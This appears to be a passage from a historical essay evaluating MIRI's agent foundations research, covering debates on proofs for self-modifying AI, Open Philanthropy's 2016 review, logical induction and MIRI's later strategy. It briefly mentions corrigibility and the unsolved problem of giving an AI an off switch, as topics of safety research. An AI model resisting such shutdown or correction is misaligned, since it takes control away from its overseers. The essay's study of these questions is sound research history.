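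Christiano's reply distinguished progress on a toy problem from progress on an important one. He agreed that the FairBot work addressed a toy problem, where one should expect fast progress. He called updateless decision theory a clear step forward on "a very idiosyncratic problem", though one could reasonably argue that the problem was worth the effort. He also agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of the probabilistic logic, and described his own work as plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution. But he defended the question behind the logic, arguing that people can think "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality" and that no formal framework captures that thought. The speed of progress on such a question isn't evidence either way about whether it matters, so someone has to argue for its importance separately.

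Fallenstein used a thought experiment to argue that an AI that modifies itself might need formal proof. In it, a software copy of Steinhardt's brain makes billions of small changes to itself to become superintelligent without losing its values. Fallenstein expected that ordinary careful reasoning would not be reliable enough. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the copy's values, a billion changes will damage them about a thousand times. To have a 99% chance of no damage, the copy would need to keep the risk of each change to about one in 100 billion. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach such confidence except formal proof. The argument assumes that the copy can't notice and repair damage as it goes, although people often can.

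Steinhardt answered that a program can restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify. For instance, it could group the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and check every transition between them. Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from the same idea, requiring a proof for each change. Steinhardt's objection was about questions that no general method can decide, but the Löbian obstacle appears when the modified program will itself approve changes based on proofs.

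Muehlhauser mentioned another difficulty in the same thread. MIRI had tried to pay the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write up its decision theory for philosophers, but the job proved too much work. A reader suggested that such difficulties might partly explain why theory moves slowly. They also make drift harder to detect, because few outsiders get to say that a problem is the wrong one.

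Yudkowsky partly agreed with the critics in an email that Soares appended to his own comments. He wrote that when one of MIRI's solutions looks hard, it marks a place where "we're flailing around". He expected techniques that would carry over to a real AI to have a simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they are open. His example was Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference, which completely failed to work but showed anyone who had seen it that giving an AI an off switch was an unsolved problem and not a joke.

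### What the reviewers found

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy arranged the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's formal work. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, they came mostly from newer staff. Four dealt with probabilities for logical statements, and one with systems that reason about computations like their own.

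Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) read each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day. The advisers knew the subject well, but three of them had dealt with MIRI before. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with MIRI about the subject in 2013, and Christiano had worked with MIRI.

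Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

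The individual reviews show that reviewers could admire a result and still doubt its relevance to safety. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They used HOL, a logic that proof assistants use, to build machinery for reasoning about a program that checks its replacement, which checks its own replacement, and so on. You choose the number of levels, and each further level requires a stronger assumption that certain very large sets exist. The outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but also pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual program that updates itself. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive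 MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety because they expected AI agents to reason mostly by heuristics.

Another paper, "Inductive Coherence", got less favorable reviews. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and the probabilities improve the longer the method runs. One professor objected that the method is extremely slow, and that someone who has to act on a probability now can't tell how close it is to its final value. An adviser added that a system could satisfy the paper's condition and still treat unproved statements as certain, as long as it would eventually correct itself.

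Soares accepted much of this. He said that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor a companion paper on learning from delayed feedback was particularly compelling alone. The first paper's method respects logical relations, so the probabilities of statements known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The second paper's method respects observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. MIRI was interested because the simple methods for the two goals did not fit together. Even a very slow method was progress, because the earlier ideal methods could not be computed at all.

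MIRI had also predicted, before seeing any reviews, that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made progress. For "Inductive Coherence", Soares gave a 60% chance of a lukewarm outside verdict and a 20% chance of a good one. If reviewers were likely to be unimpressed either way, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against the work. But in that case MIRI had little evidence to offer outsiders in the work's favor, and Soares admitted that half-formed mathematical intuitions are really difficult to convey.

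Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change which kind of AI came first. The second belief has held up poorly. Ten years later, the most capable systems are trained neural networks, the kind of AI the advisers expected the work to help with least. The first belief is still disputed, and it could be true even if MIRI's own theory never supplied that understanding.

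Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. It called its judgement of relevance "particularly tentative", and some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable if done well. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of AI values in depth when almost nobody else did.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best result, the fifth item in the review, was still unpublished and confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Scott Garrabrant published it in September 2016 with Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor.

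An outside reviewer illustrated the problem with the 10^100th decimal digit of π, which nobody knows. Under ordinary probability theory, the chance that this digit is 7 is either 0 or 1, because the definition of π determines the answer. We would like to assign a probability of about 1/10, and to have the probabilities for the ten possible digits add up to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

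1. Every day, a program that searches for proofs announces more theorems, and the market sets a price for each statement.
2. A trader is an efficient (polynomial-time) program that reads the prices and places orders. Its orders must change continuously as the prices change.
3. To value a trader's holdings, consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements that the announced theorems have not ruled out.
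4. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose the ten shares for one digit cost $1.20 in total. A trader can sell one of each, collect $1.20 and pay out $1, since exactly one digit is right. If the market kept making this mistake on new digits, the trader's gains would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it. Or suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "this digit is 7", when a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells these shares keeps 30 cents nine times out of ten and loses 70 cents the other time, for an average profit of 20 cents. The trader can limit its risk by having only a few bets open at once. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program can find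 a better pattern in the digits.

To show that such a market exists, the paper combines all the traders into one, with limits on what each can lose. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the combined trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. An algorithm can find prices close enough to these, but far too slowly for practical use.

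This is a good formalisation by Carnap's standards. The condition is short and exact, and many desired properties follow from it, including the two that MIRI had been unable to combine. But the adviser's complaint about "Inductive Coherence" applies here too, because the condition rules out only mistakes that go on forever. You could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense and the market would still count as a logical inductor, so a machine that has to act on a particular day has no guarantee that that day's prices are sensible.

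Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regards as outstanding. This supports Soares's claim that the earlier papers were leading somewhere that reviewers reading them one at a time couldn't see. But it was a single review, and Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical of the research's value. That year Dewey put the chance that a mature version of this kind of theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%. He was willing to support some of the work at those odds, partly because few others would.

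Later researchers have used logical induction mainly to build more theory, such as Garrabrant's attempt at a decision theory and Demski's limited result on tiling. Because other people have built on the definition, it passes one of Carnap's tests. But this work is all about idealised agents, so it doesn't show that logical induction has made any actual AI system safer.

### How MIRI judged its own programme

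MIRI began moving some of its effort to other work while the review was still under way. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, about machine learning, and in 2017 it started new research directions that involved much more engineering. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the 2017 directions. The newsletter *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that they had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus.

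Soares was describing the programme that had replaced the formal work as MIRI's priority, not the formal work itself. MIRI was still doing some of the older kind of research. The newsletter named two pieces of theory as the most interesting work MIRI had written up publicly that year: Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* and *Infra-Bayesianism* by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

MIRI later made policy and public communication its main focus. One employee, giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Such influence on how people think would fit the aim of removing confusion, but the claim would be more convincing from somebody outside MIRI, or with an example of a designer who avoided a mistake because of the team's ideas.

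People who still do formal theory in 2025 and 2026 mostly offer theorems with explicit assumptions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give exact conditions under which an agent has no reason to rewrite itself, and Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which two observers' concepts must match. ARC has come closest to a result that experiments could disprove, because anyone can measure how well its methods compete with sampling. But ARC still has to show that its approach works on trained networks, where the danger would be, and not only on random ones.

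Mainstream researchers have adopted MIRI's questions more readily than its mathematics. By 2017, researchers at Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility and how to specify values, two of the headings in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. Dewey noted that the work on logic and decision theory had won far fewer advocates among AI researchers. Corrigibility was one of the least finished problems on the agenda, and Berkeley's researchers could redefine it for the kinds of systems they worked with.
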